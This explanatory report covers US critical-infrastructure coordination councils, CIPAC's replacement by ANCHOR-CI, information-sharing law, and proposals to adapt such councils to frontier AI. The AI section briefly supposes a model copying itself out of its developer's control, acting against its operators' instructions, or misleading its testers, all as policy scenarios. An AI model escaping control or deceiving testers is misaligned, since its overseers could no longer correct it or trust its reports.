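# Industry-government coordination councils for frontier AI safety

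## What are industry-government coordination councils, and why are they proposed for frontier AI?

An industry-government coordination council is a standing body in which companies in one industry and the public agencies that deal with it exchange information about threats and prepare joint advice on policy. The United States has the most developed set of these councils and organises them around critical infrastructure. The Clinton Administration (1998), in its white paper on Presidential Decision Directive 63, defined critical infrastructure as the physical and computer-based systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government", such as telecommunications, energy, banking, transport, water and emergency services. Private companies own and run most of these systems, so a government that wants to protect them depends on the companies' staff, who know far more than its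 own officials about where the weak points are.

A council has a stable membership that meets year after year, usually under a charter. Companies report intrusions and weaknesses to government agencies, and the agencies pass on warnings, some drawn from intelligence. Members also advise on matters such as which security practices a sector should adopt or where the government should spend its research money. A council cannot license companies, inspect their plants or fine them, and companies can ignore its advice.

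Councils are easy to confuse with several similar bodies. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a member organisation that collects and distributes threat information within a sector day to day, while a council deals with plans and policy. A self-regulatory organisation is run by an industry and sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency. A regulator gets its powers from statute and can use them against companies without their consent.

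| Body | Main work | Can it compel companies? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination council | Exchanges information with government, gives joint advice | No | The water sector's paired councils |
| ISAC | Collects threat reports, sends out warnings | No | WaterISAC |
| Public advisory committee | Advises government, largely in the open | No | FEMA Review Council |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Writes and enforces rules for an industry | Yes, its own members | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (US brokerage firms) |
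| Regulator | Licenses, inspects and penalises | Yes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

Coordination councils most closely resemble public advisory committees, but the law treats them differently. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires committees of outsiders who advise federal agencies to have balanced membership, meet in public and keep public records, unless they are exempt. For example, members of the public could register to watch a meeting of the FEMA Review Council, which advises on the future of the federal disaster agency, and the agenda included a public vote on the draft final report, according to Govly's *Notice of Public Meeting* (2026). The infrastructure councils discuss weaknesses that would be unsafe to reveal in public, such as which pumps an intruder could switch off from abroad. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) therefore exempted them from FACA, first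 under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) framework, which ended in March 2025, and since July 2026 under its replacement, ANCHOR-CI. The councils' papers are still subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, according to a commentary in CyberScoop.

### How the pieces fit together in the water sector

The US government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, and each has a sector risk management agency, the federal department or agency that leads the government's work with that sector. For water, it is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its counterpart is the Sector Coordinating Council (SCC), a council of owners, operators and trade associations that represents the sector to the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, supports the whole system. CISA's *Sector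 Coordinating Councils* describes SCCs as self-organised and self-governed, in wording that predates ANCHOR-CI.

The SCC's counterpart is the Government Coordinating Council (GCC), made up of federal, state, local and tribal agencies. According to CISA's *Government Coordinating Councils*, an official from the sector risk management agency chairs it and a DHS official co-chairs. WaterISAC operates alongside the two councils and serves the utilities directly.

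In an ordinary year, most of this work is planning. The SCC contributes to the sector's security plan and to an annual submission to DHS, comments on research priorities, helps prepare exercises and circulates good cybersecurity practice. The GCC gives the agencies a place to settle their differences. EPA brings the parties together, and a 2003 directive, no longer in force, also made it responsible for conducting or supporting assessments of the sector's vulnerabilities. WaterISAC sends out notices, such as its warning on 29 May 2026 of a critical flaw in a product from the security company Fortinet that attackers were already exploiting. A water plant soon stops without electricity, so the chairs and vice-chairs of the SCCs also had a cross-sector council, which CISA described in 2020 as the place for problems that spread from one sector to another.

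If intruders began shutting down pumps at several utilities on the same night, WaterISAC would gather the first reports, remove details that identify the victims, and send the technical signs of the attack to its other members. Utilities, suppliers and government would communicate through the SCC on questions such as which spare parts are running short. The GCC would try to keep EPA, DHS and the states from contradicting one another in public, and EPA would lead the federal side of the discussions. The utilities would still repair their own pumps, and the police and intelligence services would pursue the intruders.

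CISA says only that the functions of an SCC "may include" these, and it leaves the sector to determine its council's role in an emergency. EPA's legal powers over drinking water come from statute. The 2003 directive expressly left such powers unchanged, and sitting on the council gives the utilities' representatives no share in them.

### From the 1998 directive to the 2024 memorandum

The arrangement began with two people per sector. The 1998 directive required each lead agency to appoint a senior officer as liaison to its sector. The liaison would consult the companies and then identify a private counterpart, the "sector coordinator". Together they would assess the sector's weaknesses and recommend a plan to remove them. The president would separately appoint a national council of infrastructure providers and state and local officials, so industry's representatives were to be chosen in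 two different ways from the start.

The same directive called for a single ISAC for the whole private sector; separate centres for each sector came later. The centre was to gather companies' reports, remove sensitive details, and share the results with industry and a new warning centre at the FBI. It would also pass information from the FBI centre back to industry. The Clinton Administration saw the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, as a possible model for its technical expertise, its skill with statistics, and its lack of any role in regulation or law enforcement. Having no such role matters because a company has little reason to report a break-in to a body that may punish it for carelessness. The directive also ordered studies of the obstacles that companies were likely to raise, including legal liability and the protection of trade secrets.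 It favoured voluntary participation and reserved regulation for cases of "a material failure of the market".

After the attacks of September 2001, the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-7* (2003) refocused the policy on terrorism. It told DHS and the agencies responsible for each sector to "continue to support sector-coordinating mechanisms", but did not define a council or say who should sit on one. It also gave DHS a year to produce a national plan. The full National Infrastructure Protection Plan, which set out the pairing of an SCC with a GCC in each sector, appeared in June 2006, about eighteen months late. DHS had already created CIPAC on 24 March 2006, according to the department's 2024 charter renewal. The councils thus grew out of presidential directives and departmental plans, and Congress's main contribution was the power to exempt them from FACA.

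The list of sectors has changed with the policy. In 2003 it included postal services and national monuments, neither of which is a separate sector today. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive 21* replaced the 2003 directive in 2013 and set the number of sectors at 16. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), known as NSM-22, then replaced that directive. NSM-22 kept the 16 sectors, as Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025) explains, and made CISA's director the national coordinator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024). It also moved away from the 1998 preference for voluntary action by giving more weight to minimum security requirements. WaterISAC's summary for its members connects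 this change with a national cyber strategy that recognised the limits of a voluntary approach.

NSM-22 is probably still in force, though its position is weak. In March 2025 the White House ordered a review of all critical infrastructure policies within 180 days, and *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts in Federal Role*, a note by the law firm Wiley, lists NSM-22 among them. No rescission appears to have followed. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, June 2026), a think tank report, still treats the memorandum as the governing framework. *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* (Brown, Brown and White, September 2026) advises companies to work out which of the 16 sectors they belong to, because federal rules on reporting cyber incidents will probably depend on it. CISA's new strategy, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *CISA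 Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*, continues to rely on sector risk management agencies. These last two sources are better evidence for the sector structure than for the memorandum, because Congress wrote the agencies' role into statute in 2021 and it would outlast NSM-22.

It is less certain that the national structure itself will last. In *Critical Infrastructure*, a report for Congress, Humphreys (2026) describes a choice between a national system and a transfer of its core functions to the states. For the national option, he suggests that Congress consider a new legal framework for partnerships that provides for confidential discussion. A complete transfer would probably leave varied local arrangements.

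### Security of AI, safety from AI, and the case for borrowing the model

Artificial intelligence is not one of the 16 sectors. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks across many fields. Proposals to bring these companies into a council address two problems. The first is security of AI, which means protecting models and data centres from attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service that steals a model or a saboteur who takes a data centre offline. The second is safety from AI, which means protecting the public from what models do or enable. For example, a model might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or act against the instructions of the people running it. The two problems can overlap, because someone who steals a model can run it without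 the developer's safeguards.

The security argument for a council is similar to the rationale for the existing ones. American Security Project argues that data centres are not designated as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them, coordinating with the industry or leading the response to an attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a non-profit that wants the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, adds that companies share weaknesses. Malicious code in a component that several developers and cloud providers use is a problem for all of them, and the first company to find it may not be the one that suffers most. Both sources are advocacy documents. They make a fair case that a coordinator is missing, but that does not by itself show that a council would be a good one.

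Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the fullest argument for using councils to manage risks from AI. Developers' safety policies focus on prevention, through testing for dangerous capabilities and setting conditions for release. Mengesha argues that even prevention that works around 99% of the time would let some failures through, and that no single actor could manage the response. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control but failed to improve itself, the developer would know how the model behaves, a cloud provider might be running the copy, infrastructure operators might be its targets, and agencies would hold the legal powers. Without a standing venue, these parties would have their first serious discussion during the crisis.

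AI companies may not build such a venue on their own. Preparation benefits everyone a little, but the burden falls on the firm that slows down or keeps staff in reserve, so each firm has a reason to wait for the others. Mengesha supports this with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players who wanted to avoid a catastrophe stopped contributing once they no longer knew where its threshold lay. The parallel with AI is plausible, though a laboratory game is very different from a negotiation between companies and governments. Mengesha's precedents include the international rules for reporting disease outbreaks, the common scale for classifying nuclear incidents, and sector risk management agencies, which convene owners and operators through standing channels. Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans, so the paper supports standing coordination in general more than it supports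 an SCC for AI.

Two further features of the industry make the council model attractive. First, there are so few frontier developers that all of them could meet together, whereas the water sector has tens of thousands of utilities. The small number is also a drawback, because CISA wants an SCC to represent firms large and small, and a council of a few very large companies would mostly represent its own members. Second, the developers hold most of the relevant knowledge, since they run the tests, watch how customers use the models and see the near misses first. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found software flaws in the spring of 2026, security contractors working for Anthropic checked each bug report, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes. An agency that wants to know what such a model can find has to ask the developer, or obtain access and test the model itself.

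The council model fits AI security much better than AI safety. The directives of 1998 and 2003 were mainly about deliberate attacks. Unlike a utility that reports an intruder, a developer that reports dangerous behaviour in its own model is disclosing a fault in its product, to an audience that may include its competitors and, through the government members, its future regulators. Mengesha expects companies to resist firm commitments about when they would act, since vagueness preserves their bargaining power. AI harms are also less clearly defined than a reactor accident or a disease outbreak, which makes it harder to agree in advance on what counts as an incident, and the older regimes had decades to build trust. Given these difficulties, Mengesha proposes a lower standard, under which a coordination mechanism must measurably improve on what the parties would manage without it but need not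 guarantee a good response.

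## How is a council created, and who decides who sits on it?

A coordination council can begin without any decision by government. Companies in a sector may meet one another, as long as they respect antitrust law, and an agency may brief them on a threat. But a legal difficulty arises if the agency wants their joint advice. According to CISA's *CIPAC FAQ* (2024), the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies when federal officials regularly meet the same outsiders to seek consensus advice or recommendations. The meetings would then have to be public.

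Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish advisory committees and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) for renewable two-year periods. CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI both depend on this power. A Secretary can therefore create the legal setting for the councils with a notice and a charter, and can end it just as easily.

### What the FACA exemption removes and what it leaves

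DHS did not use its power to exempt advisory committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) for more than three years, despite many requests, partly out of respect for open government. *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (Federal Register, March 2006), the notice that founded CIPAC, explains why the department changed course. Private companies owned about 85% of critical infrastructure, and congressional auditors had found that they still resisted sharing information about it with DHS. FACA also made it hard to meet privately in an emergency, because an agency has to give 15 days' notice before it can close a meeting to the public. The act has exceptions to its disclosure rules, but many people thought an agency that relied on them ran a serious risk of losing in court, and DHS's talks with the Justice Department strengthened that view.

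Two of the department's advisory bodies had concluded that it needed the exemption. One of them, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, called the exemption "essential" and predicted that it would make information flow much more efficiently. Infrastructure executives held many of that council's seats, so it was partly recommending privacy for its own industries. No trial or comparison supported its prediction. The 15-day rule is a stronger argument for the exemption, because operators under attack cannot wait two weeks to meet privately.

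A former CISA official notes in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that the exemption lets the department skip public notices and records and choose members for expertise rather than balance. The councils' papers remain subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the department may withhold all or part of them under the act's nine exemptions, which cover trade secrets and information that could endanger someone's life, among other things. The department's FOIA office makes the final decision, so a company cannot be sure in advance that a document will stay private. CISA also warns of a gap at state level, because state and local officials sit on the government side and every state has its own open-records law, some with no explicit protection for infrastructure information. A state could therefore release a paper that the department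 withholds.

DHS restored some openness through its own rules. It posted a brief agenda for most meetings, and each council had to publish its charter and a current member list. In 2006 the department promised quarterly notices of membership changes and at least four meetings a year. By 2018 the notices had become annual, and DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) called only for CIPAC to meet as often as necessary. Because these rules were department policy, a Secretary could change them without asking Congress.

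A drawback of closed meetings is that member companies could comment on a planned rule before the public has seen it. CISA's guidance cautions that these meetings are "not necessarily the appropriate forum" for discussing future rules, but it allows officials to ask participants for feedback before publishing a new or modified rule.

### How a sector formed its council under CIPAC

Under CIPAC, companies and trade associations in a sector organised their own SCC and wrote its charter, including the criteria for membership. The sector risk management agency then recognised the council as representative of the sector. Any organisation that the SCC admitted afterwards became a member of CIPAC once CISA, the secretariat, received notice.

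DHS did check the names, accepting owners and operators of infrastructure and trade associations that represented them. The membership list in a second Federal Register notice, from June 2006, shows that the sectors made very different choices within that definition. The chemical sector had 16 industry associations and only two companies, DuPont and Rhodia. Information technology had 29 members, most of them individual companies such as Microsoft, Cisco and IBM. Communications had six members. BellSouth and Verizon appeared on both of those lists, an early sign that large firms did not fit neatly into one sector.

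Two charters from 2024 show the kinds of rules that sectors wrote for themselves. The DIB SCC (2024) charter, which governs the council for defence contractors, admits bodies that represent defence companies if they can show which companies' interests they represent. Lobbyists, consultants and lawyers cannot serve unless they are employees of a company in the sector or of its trade associations. EISCC's *EIS SCC Charter* (2024), which governs the council for election technology suppliers, lets each member organisation appoint its representative by its own internal procedure, without government involvement.

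CIPAC as a whole had looser rules on lobbyists than the defence council. A 2010 presidential ban kept them out of its meetings until the White House budget office lifted the ban in 2014. DHS's *Charter of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council*, which the Secretary signed in November 2018, allowed registered lobbyists to attend if they represented an organisation or an industry, but not as individuals.

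The 2018 charter let each council decide on its own officers and voting rules. It barred an SCC from requiring fees or dues for membership when it acted as an adviser to government, but a council could set up a separate non-profit body for other work. Members normally paid their own costs, although DHS could cover some travel. The department put its annual operating costs at $750,000 plus the pay of five permanent staff. A seat was free in principle, but a small utility still had to spare someone to fill it. The 2022 charter required the chair to hold a top-secret clearance or have a deputy who held one and could make decisions on the chair's behalf.

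Academics, non-profit researchers and companies that owned no infrastructure could usually take part only as subject matter experts. A council or its lead agency could invite them to explain a technical question, but they could not join the deliberations that produced the council's advice or lead a working group. They could still advise the department separately.

The self-government of SCCs also did not extend to CIPAC meetings. A CISA employee, the designated federal officer, had to approve each meeting and its agenda. Another trained official attended, admitted only people on the roster and could adjourn the meeting. These rules did not apply when the members of an SCC met on their own, unless the government had asked them for joint advice.

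Federal control was already growing before CIPAC ended. Under the 2018 charter, the lead agency was to recognise a council as "appropriately representative". The 2022 DHS charter required the agency to confirm every year that the council was balanced, with diverse expertise from across the sector. It also let CISA set up a cross-sector working group, act as its only sponsor and chair, and pick its members from among CIPAC's participants. Under the earlier text, a standing group of that kind needed the agreement of the council chairs or lead agencies of the sectors involved.

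### The end of CIPAC in March 2025

On 19 February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14217, which called for a smaller federal bureaucracy. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended CIPAC in a notice dated 12 March, according to CISA's archived page *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the administration gave little explanation beyond general remarks that CIPAC was too inflexible for current threats.

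The SCCs survived because they were independent bodies that had always been able to meet without the government. But they could no longer meet with federal agencies to give group advice without triggering FACA's requirements. An agency could still brief companies, and a single company could still give its own opinion. Other channels stayed open, such as CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and a similar centre at the National Security Agency. None of these was a standing forum where a whole sector worked out a common position with the government.

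In March 2025, associations from the electricity, oil and gas industries wrote to the secretaries of homeland security and energy, asking to explore alternatives to CIPAC that would preserve the exemption. GPA Midstream (2025), a trade body for natural gas processors, published the letter. The oil and gas sector then stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS restored legal protections, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from a national security think tank. Representatives of several other industries told reporters that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials.

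These accounts come from industry representatives who wanted the framework restored, and nobody appears to have measured how much information the government lost. Still, the oil and gas case is specific, and it fits the reason DHS gave in 2006 for creating the exemption. The gap lasted nearly sixteen months. DHS had a replacement in final review early in 2026, but leadership turmoil at the department delayed it.

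### ANCHOR-CI and the new powers of the CISA director

DHS chartered ANCHOR-CI in June 2026 and announced it in the Federal Register on 1 July. The framework allows four types of council:

- **Sector councils** continue the pairing of SCCs and GCCs.
- **Cross-sector councils** deal with threats and dependencies that affect several sectors, such as hostile drones.
- **Industry councils** serve industries whose work spans several sectors, such as cloud computing. This type would be the most natural home for an AI council.
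- **Regional councils** deal with local risks, such as hurricanes or droughts, and must give rural operators access and representation.

Industry set up a partnership for cross-sector work in 1999, earlier than this list suggests. Its successor, the CI Cross-Sector Council, described itself as "industry organized and managed" in its *Critical Infrastructure Cross Sector Council Charter* (2023). The larger change in 2026 is in who selects the members. A lead agency such as EPA can recommend them, but the CISA director has the final say and can also remove a member. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official who now runs a non-profit for cross-sector coordination, reports that the director must also approve the councils themselves, their leaders and their subject matter experts. The director can also add participants.

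Under the new framework, companies may still form an SCC and propose who should lead it, but CISA can refuse. ExecutiveGov still describes the councils as self-organised and self-governed, which can be true only in a weaker sense than before.

Under CIPAC, a council could send its recommendations to DHS, its lead agency or other federal departments. ANCHOR-CI's councils instead advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through the CISA director, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). The director who approves the advisers therefore also passes on their recommendations. CISA had only an acting director, Nick Andersen, when the framework began.

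DHS's July notice omits many of the CIPAC charter's provisions on governance, ethics, meetings and record-keeping, which HSToday expects to appear in bylaws or further guidance. The notice requires each council to represent a cross-section of its community, including members of different sizes and from different places, but it doesn't specify how CISA will judge this. No bylaws, list of approved councils or roster of members appears to have come out by early October 2026. Until they do, a company cannot tell what would count for or against its application.

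### What legal protection CIPAC really gave

ANCHOR-CI and CIPAC both exempt meetings from public transparency laws, though press reports disagree about what CIPAC protected. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presents the exemption as a key difference between the two. However, the founding notice of 2006 exempted CIPAC from FACA, and the charters of 2018 and 2022 repeat the exemption. In its final renewal of the charter, DHS stated in the Federal Register's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) that its secretaries had exempted CIPAC "since its inception".

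Liability is harder to settle, because experienced people in the industry believe they have lost legal protections. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks liability protections that CIPAC had. The security chief of the health sector's ISAC told the outlet that companies had counted on legal protections "built into the old CIPAC framework". Yet the 2018 DHS charter has no clause that shields members from lawsuits, regulators or antitrust enforcement. The founding notice doesn't offer such a shield either, and invokes section 871 only to create CIPAC and exempt it from FACA. DHS described its 2024 revision as administrative updates and clarifications, so it probably didn't add a new immunity.

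CIPAC itself therefore probably never gave antitrust or liability protection. People who miss it may be thinking of the privacy of its meetings, which made frank remarks less likely to reach a plaintiff's lawyer, or of separate statutes that protect some of the information companies share. For a new council, a Secretary can restore privacy by notice, but only a statute can give companies immunity from lawsuits or antitrust claims.

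Like ANCHOR-CI, CIPAC had to seek renewal every two years, and secretaries renewed it for almost two decades. It was therefore a misunderstanding when an official at WaterISAC told Smart Cities Dive that ANCHOR-CI's "limited terms" worried her.

| | CIPAC (2006–2025) | ANCHOR-CI (since July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 871 | Section 871 |
| Exempt from FACA | Yes | Yes |
| Own antitrust or liability protection | None in the founding notice or 2018 charter | None reported |
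| Types of council | Sector and cross-sector | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional |
| Who admits members of an SCC | The SCC, under its own charter | The CISA director, after any recommendation by the lead agency |
| Government check on membership | Lead agency recognises the council as representative | CISA approves councils, leaders and members, and can remove or add members |
| Outside experts | A council or lead agency invites them | CISA approves them |
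| Advice goes to | DHS, the lead agency and other departments | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the CISA director |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable |
| Detailed rules | In the CIPAC charter and each council's own charter | Largely left to bylaws or further guidance |

### Independence, consistency and accountability

Sector councils had faults when they chose their own members. The former official writing in CyberScoop worked with them for more than a decade and recalls stagnant membership, uneven advice and barriers to newcomers that varied with each sector's rules. According to FDD, CISA's panel of industry advisers noted in 2022 that sectors differed in their ability to support national work on risk, and urged the government to include more of the companies whose failure would do the most damage. A director who can appoint members directly could fill such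 gaps and could assemble a group during an attack without waiting for a whole industry to agree on its representatives.

However, companies may speak less freely in a body whose membership a federal official controls. An HSToday article warns of more bureaucracy and slower procedures, and argues that self-government helped councils respond quickly and keep their members' confidence. Its author runs an organisation that coordinates infrastructure companies outside government, so she has a stake in the outcome. The worry about candour is still reasonable, because a company that criticises CISA's handling of an incident now does so in front of the agency that can end its membership.

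The problem with ANCHOR-CI is that it combines government appointment with secrecy. An agency also chooses the members of an ordinary federal committee, but FACA requires balance and openness, and tells agencies to guard against undue influence by whoever makes the appointments. CIPAC's councils lacked those safeguards, but industry chose its own members, which gave the councils some distance from the government. ANCHOR-CI has neither the FACA safeguards nor that distance. CISA could use its powers well, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had removed a member for poor attendance or for unwelcome advice.

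FDD, which supports the stronger federal role, recommends that CISA publish its eligibility criteria, let sectors nominate candidates and explain its membership decisions. These steps would require little of CISA. They would not reveal the content of meetings, so the reason for the exemption would still hold. Anyone could also test the claim of greater accountability by comparing the published criteria with the list of members.

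### Germany and Australia

Germany's UP KRITIS, which began with a federal plan in 2007, is a partnership of infrastructure operators, their associations and government agencies. Operators of critical infrastructure in Germany and national trade associations in the relevant sectors can apply to join. The Federal Office for Information Security, the country's cybersecurity agency, runs the secretariat. Much of the work takes place in groups for particular industries or topics, and the spokespeople who lead these groups usually come from the participants.

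Australia's Trusted Information Sharing Network dates from 2003. Its sector groups include owners and operators, industry bodies and government agencies. The Department of Home Affairs administers the network, a role similar to CISA's under ANCHOR-CI, but an industry member usually chairs each sector group, with support from officials.

German and Australian law requires many operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, whether or not they belong to the network. Officials in both countries can let industry lead the discussion because they do not depend on it for the most important reports.

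## What do infrastructure councils share, and how well does it work?

The US government still relies on companies to volunteer much of what it learns about attacks on private infrastructure. That will partly change if a federal reporting rule, which had reached the White House by 1 October 2026, passes its final review. Under the rule, as described in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), larger companies in the 16 sectors would have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, probably from early 2027. Reporting failed attacks and weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited would remain voluntary.

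### What companies and agencies exchange

Councils handle only some of the information that passes between the two sides. ISACs and CISA's own services carry most of the rest.

| Information | Example | Usual channel |
|---|---|---|
| Threat indicators | The internet address an intruder is using | ISACs and CISA's automated exchange |
| Vulnerabilities | A flaw in software that controls valves | The manufacturer and CISA, then ISAC alerts |
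| Incident reports | A utility's account of a break-in | CISA, the FBI, the lead agency or an ISAC |
| Dependencies between sectors | How long a hospital can run without mains water | Sector and cross-sector councils |
| Classified briefings | Intelligence on a foreign hacking group | CISA, the FBI and lead agencies, to people with clearances |
| Draft plans and policy | A proposed list of basic security practices | Councils |

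Councils meet too rarely to pass on urgent warnings. An intruder's internet address may be useless within days, once the intruder switches to another, but a plan for a long power cut stays useful for years. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a review of 14 federal agencies by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found a similar division of labour. All 14 gave briefings on cyber threats and issued written reports, nine worked through ISACs, and six used councils or working groups.

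The fastest channel is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA set up in 2016. It accepts machine-readable indicators and sends them to participants in real time, so nobody has to write a warning first. Participants include companies, federal and state agencies, foreign partners and ISACs. CISA must get a company's consent before identifying it to other federal agencies.

Classified briefings reach fewer people because attendees need a security clearance. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports 1,991 active private-sector clearances in 2024. An executive with a clearance can hear about a foreign hacking group but cannot repeat the details to an engineer without one, even if that engineer runs the firewall. Agencies therefore rewrite some intelligence in unclassified form. The Intelligence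 Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) describes one Treasury office that does this for the financial sector and has the department's intelligence staff verify the result before banks see it.

### How news of a flaw travels

Suppose an engineer at a water utility discovers that a remote-access product lets anyone log in to the pump controls without a password. The utility tells the manufacturer, which has to write the fix, and may also tell CISA. CISA can then act as go-between and agree with the manufacturer on when to publish the flaw. This stage is usually private because publishing the flaw before a fix exists would show attackers where to look.

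Other utilities are exposed in the meantime, so the engineer also reports the flaw to WaterISAC. Its analysts remove the utility's name and send members a warning that advises them to disconnect the product from the internet. The warning carries a label that limits who may see it. If the engineer also found traces of an intruder, the utility or WaterISAC can submit them through AIS, which sends them to participants in other sectors.

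Once the repair is ready, the manufacturer and CISA publish an advisory. If attackers are already using the flaw, CISA adds it to a public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and federal civilian agencies, but not the utilities, must install the repair by a deadline. Since June 2026, that deadline can be as short as three days for the most dangerous flaws, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

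The water sector's council might not discuss the flaw for weeks. Its members would then want to know why so many utilities had connected the product to the internet, whether small utilities could afford to replace it, and whether EPA should issue guidance. If power companies used the same product, a cross-sector council could discuss the problem.

### Labels and protected documents

The label on WaterISAC's warning comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention maintained by an international association of incident response teams. Red restricts information to the individuals who receive it. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need it, and a stricter version excludes clients. Green lets them share it within a wider community, such as all water utilities, and Clear lets them publish it.

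The protocol has no legal force. A member who leaks an Amber warning may lose access to future warnings, but the label does not stop a court from ordering disclosure or an agency from releasing the warning under FOIA.

A company can get legal protection for information it shares through the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which is based on a 2002 statute. The company voluntarily submits a document to DHS, asks for protection in writing, and certifies that the information is not normally public. If the programme's staff accept the document, they mark it and give access only to trained officials who need it. The government then cannot release it under FOIA, and state and local bodies cannot release their copies under their own records laws. For these documents, the programme resolves CISA's concern about state officials on the councils.

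The statute also restricts the use of a protected document in civil lawsuits without the company's consent. It does not protect the facts in the document if an agency learns them some other way, so a company cannot hide a known defect from a regulator by submitting it to the programme. The procedure suits information that remains sensitive for years, such as a plan showing a pumping station's weak points.

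### The 2015 information-sharing act and its two lapses

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers fast exchanges. It protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators, such as the technical traces of an attack or the method for exploiting a flaw, and defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks the attacker's messages. Before sharing, a company must remove personal details not directly related to the threat.

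The act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing information. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, but they still cannot fix prices or divide up customers. Agencies cannot release the shared information under FOIA or state records laws. *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale (2025), adds that a company does not waive legal privilege by sharing, and that the act limits the use of shared information for regulatory enforcement. Sharing is voluntary, and Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that recipients have no duty to act on what they receive. If they had such a duty, a small utility might prefer not to receive warnings that it lacked the staff to follow up.

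Much of a council's business falls outside the act, including power cuts, spare parts and draft policy. A company that reports a break-in can still be sued over the break-in itself. The act generally protects a company from lawsuits for telling the government about a threat only if the company uses a channel that DHS designates, such as AIS. A remark at a council meeting may not qualify. A report that an AI model had misled its testers probably would not qualify either, because the act concerns threats to information systems.

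Congress set the act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. On 12 November Congress extended it through 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days before a spending law of 3 February renewed it to 30 September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that another funding law would move the date to 11 December. The act was in force in late November 2026, with less than three weeks left.

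A lapse does not make sharing illegal, and it removes protection only from information that companies share afterward. A company's lawyers then have to decide whether other laws, such as ordinary antitrust rules, allow each new exchange.

Both parties support a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill. The Senate has not begun debating its own version because a vote to do so failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House text would also define AI, which the current act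 does not mention.

### Why a company might keep an incident to itself

Legal protection makes sharing less burdensome, but staff still have to write the report, and customers may hear about the break-in. Most of the benefit goes to other companies. In a simple model, five firms each have an incident to report in every round. Sharing lowers a firm's own payoff by 3 and raises the payoff of each of the other four by 2.

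In a single round, no firm shares, because each is better off by 3 if it stays silent, whatever the others do. All five therefore end up with 0. If all five shared, each would receive 4 × 2 = 8 from the others and lose 3 by sharing, for a gain of 5.

The result can change if the firms meet round after round and permanently exclude anyone who withholds. A firm that stays silent while the others share gets 8 once and nothing afterwards, while a firm that shares gets 5 every time. Let *d* be the value that a firm puts on the next round relative to the present one, so that with a *d* of 0.9, a gain of 10 next time is worth 9 now. Steady sharing is then worth 5 + 5*d* + 5*d*² and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − *d*). Sharing pays if:

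5/(1 − *d*) ≥ 8, or *d* ≥ 0.375

Firms that expect to keep working together should pass that test easily. But *d* also falls when they doubt that the group will last. If a firm would value a guaranteed next round at 0.9 of the present one but sees only a 40% chance that the group will meet again, its *d* is 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4) and it does not share. Firms therefore have less reason to share when a council or a legal protection may disappear at the next deadline.

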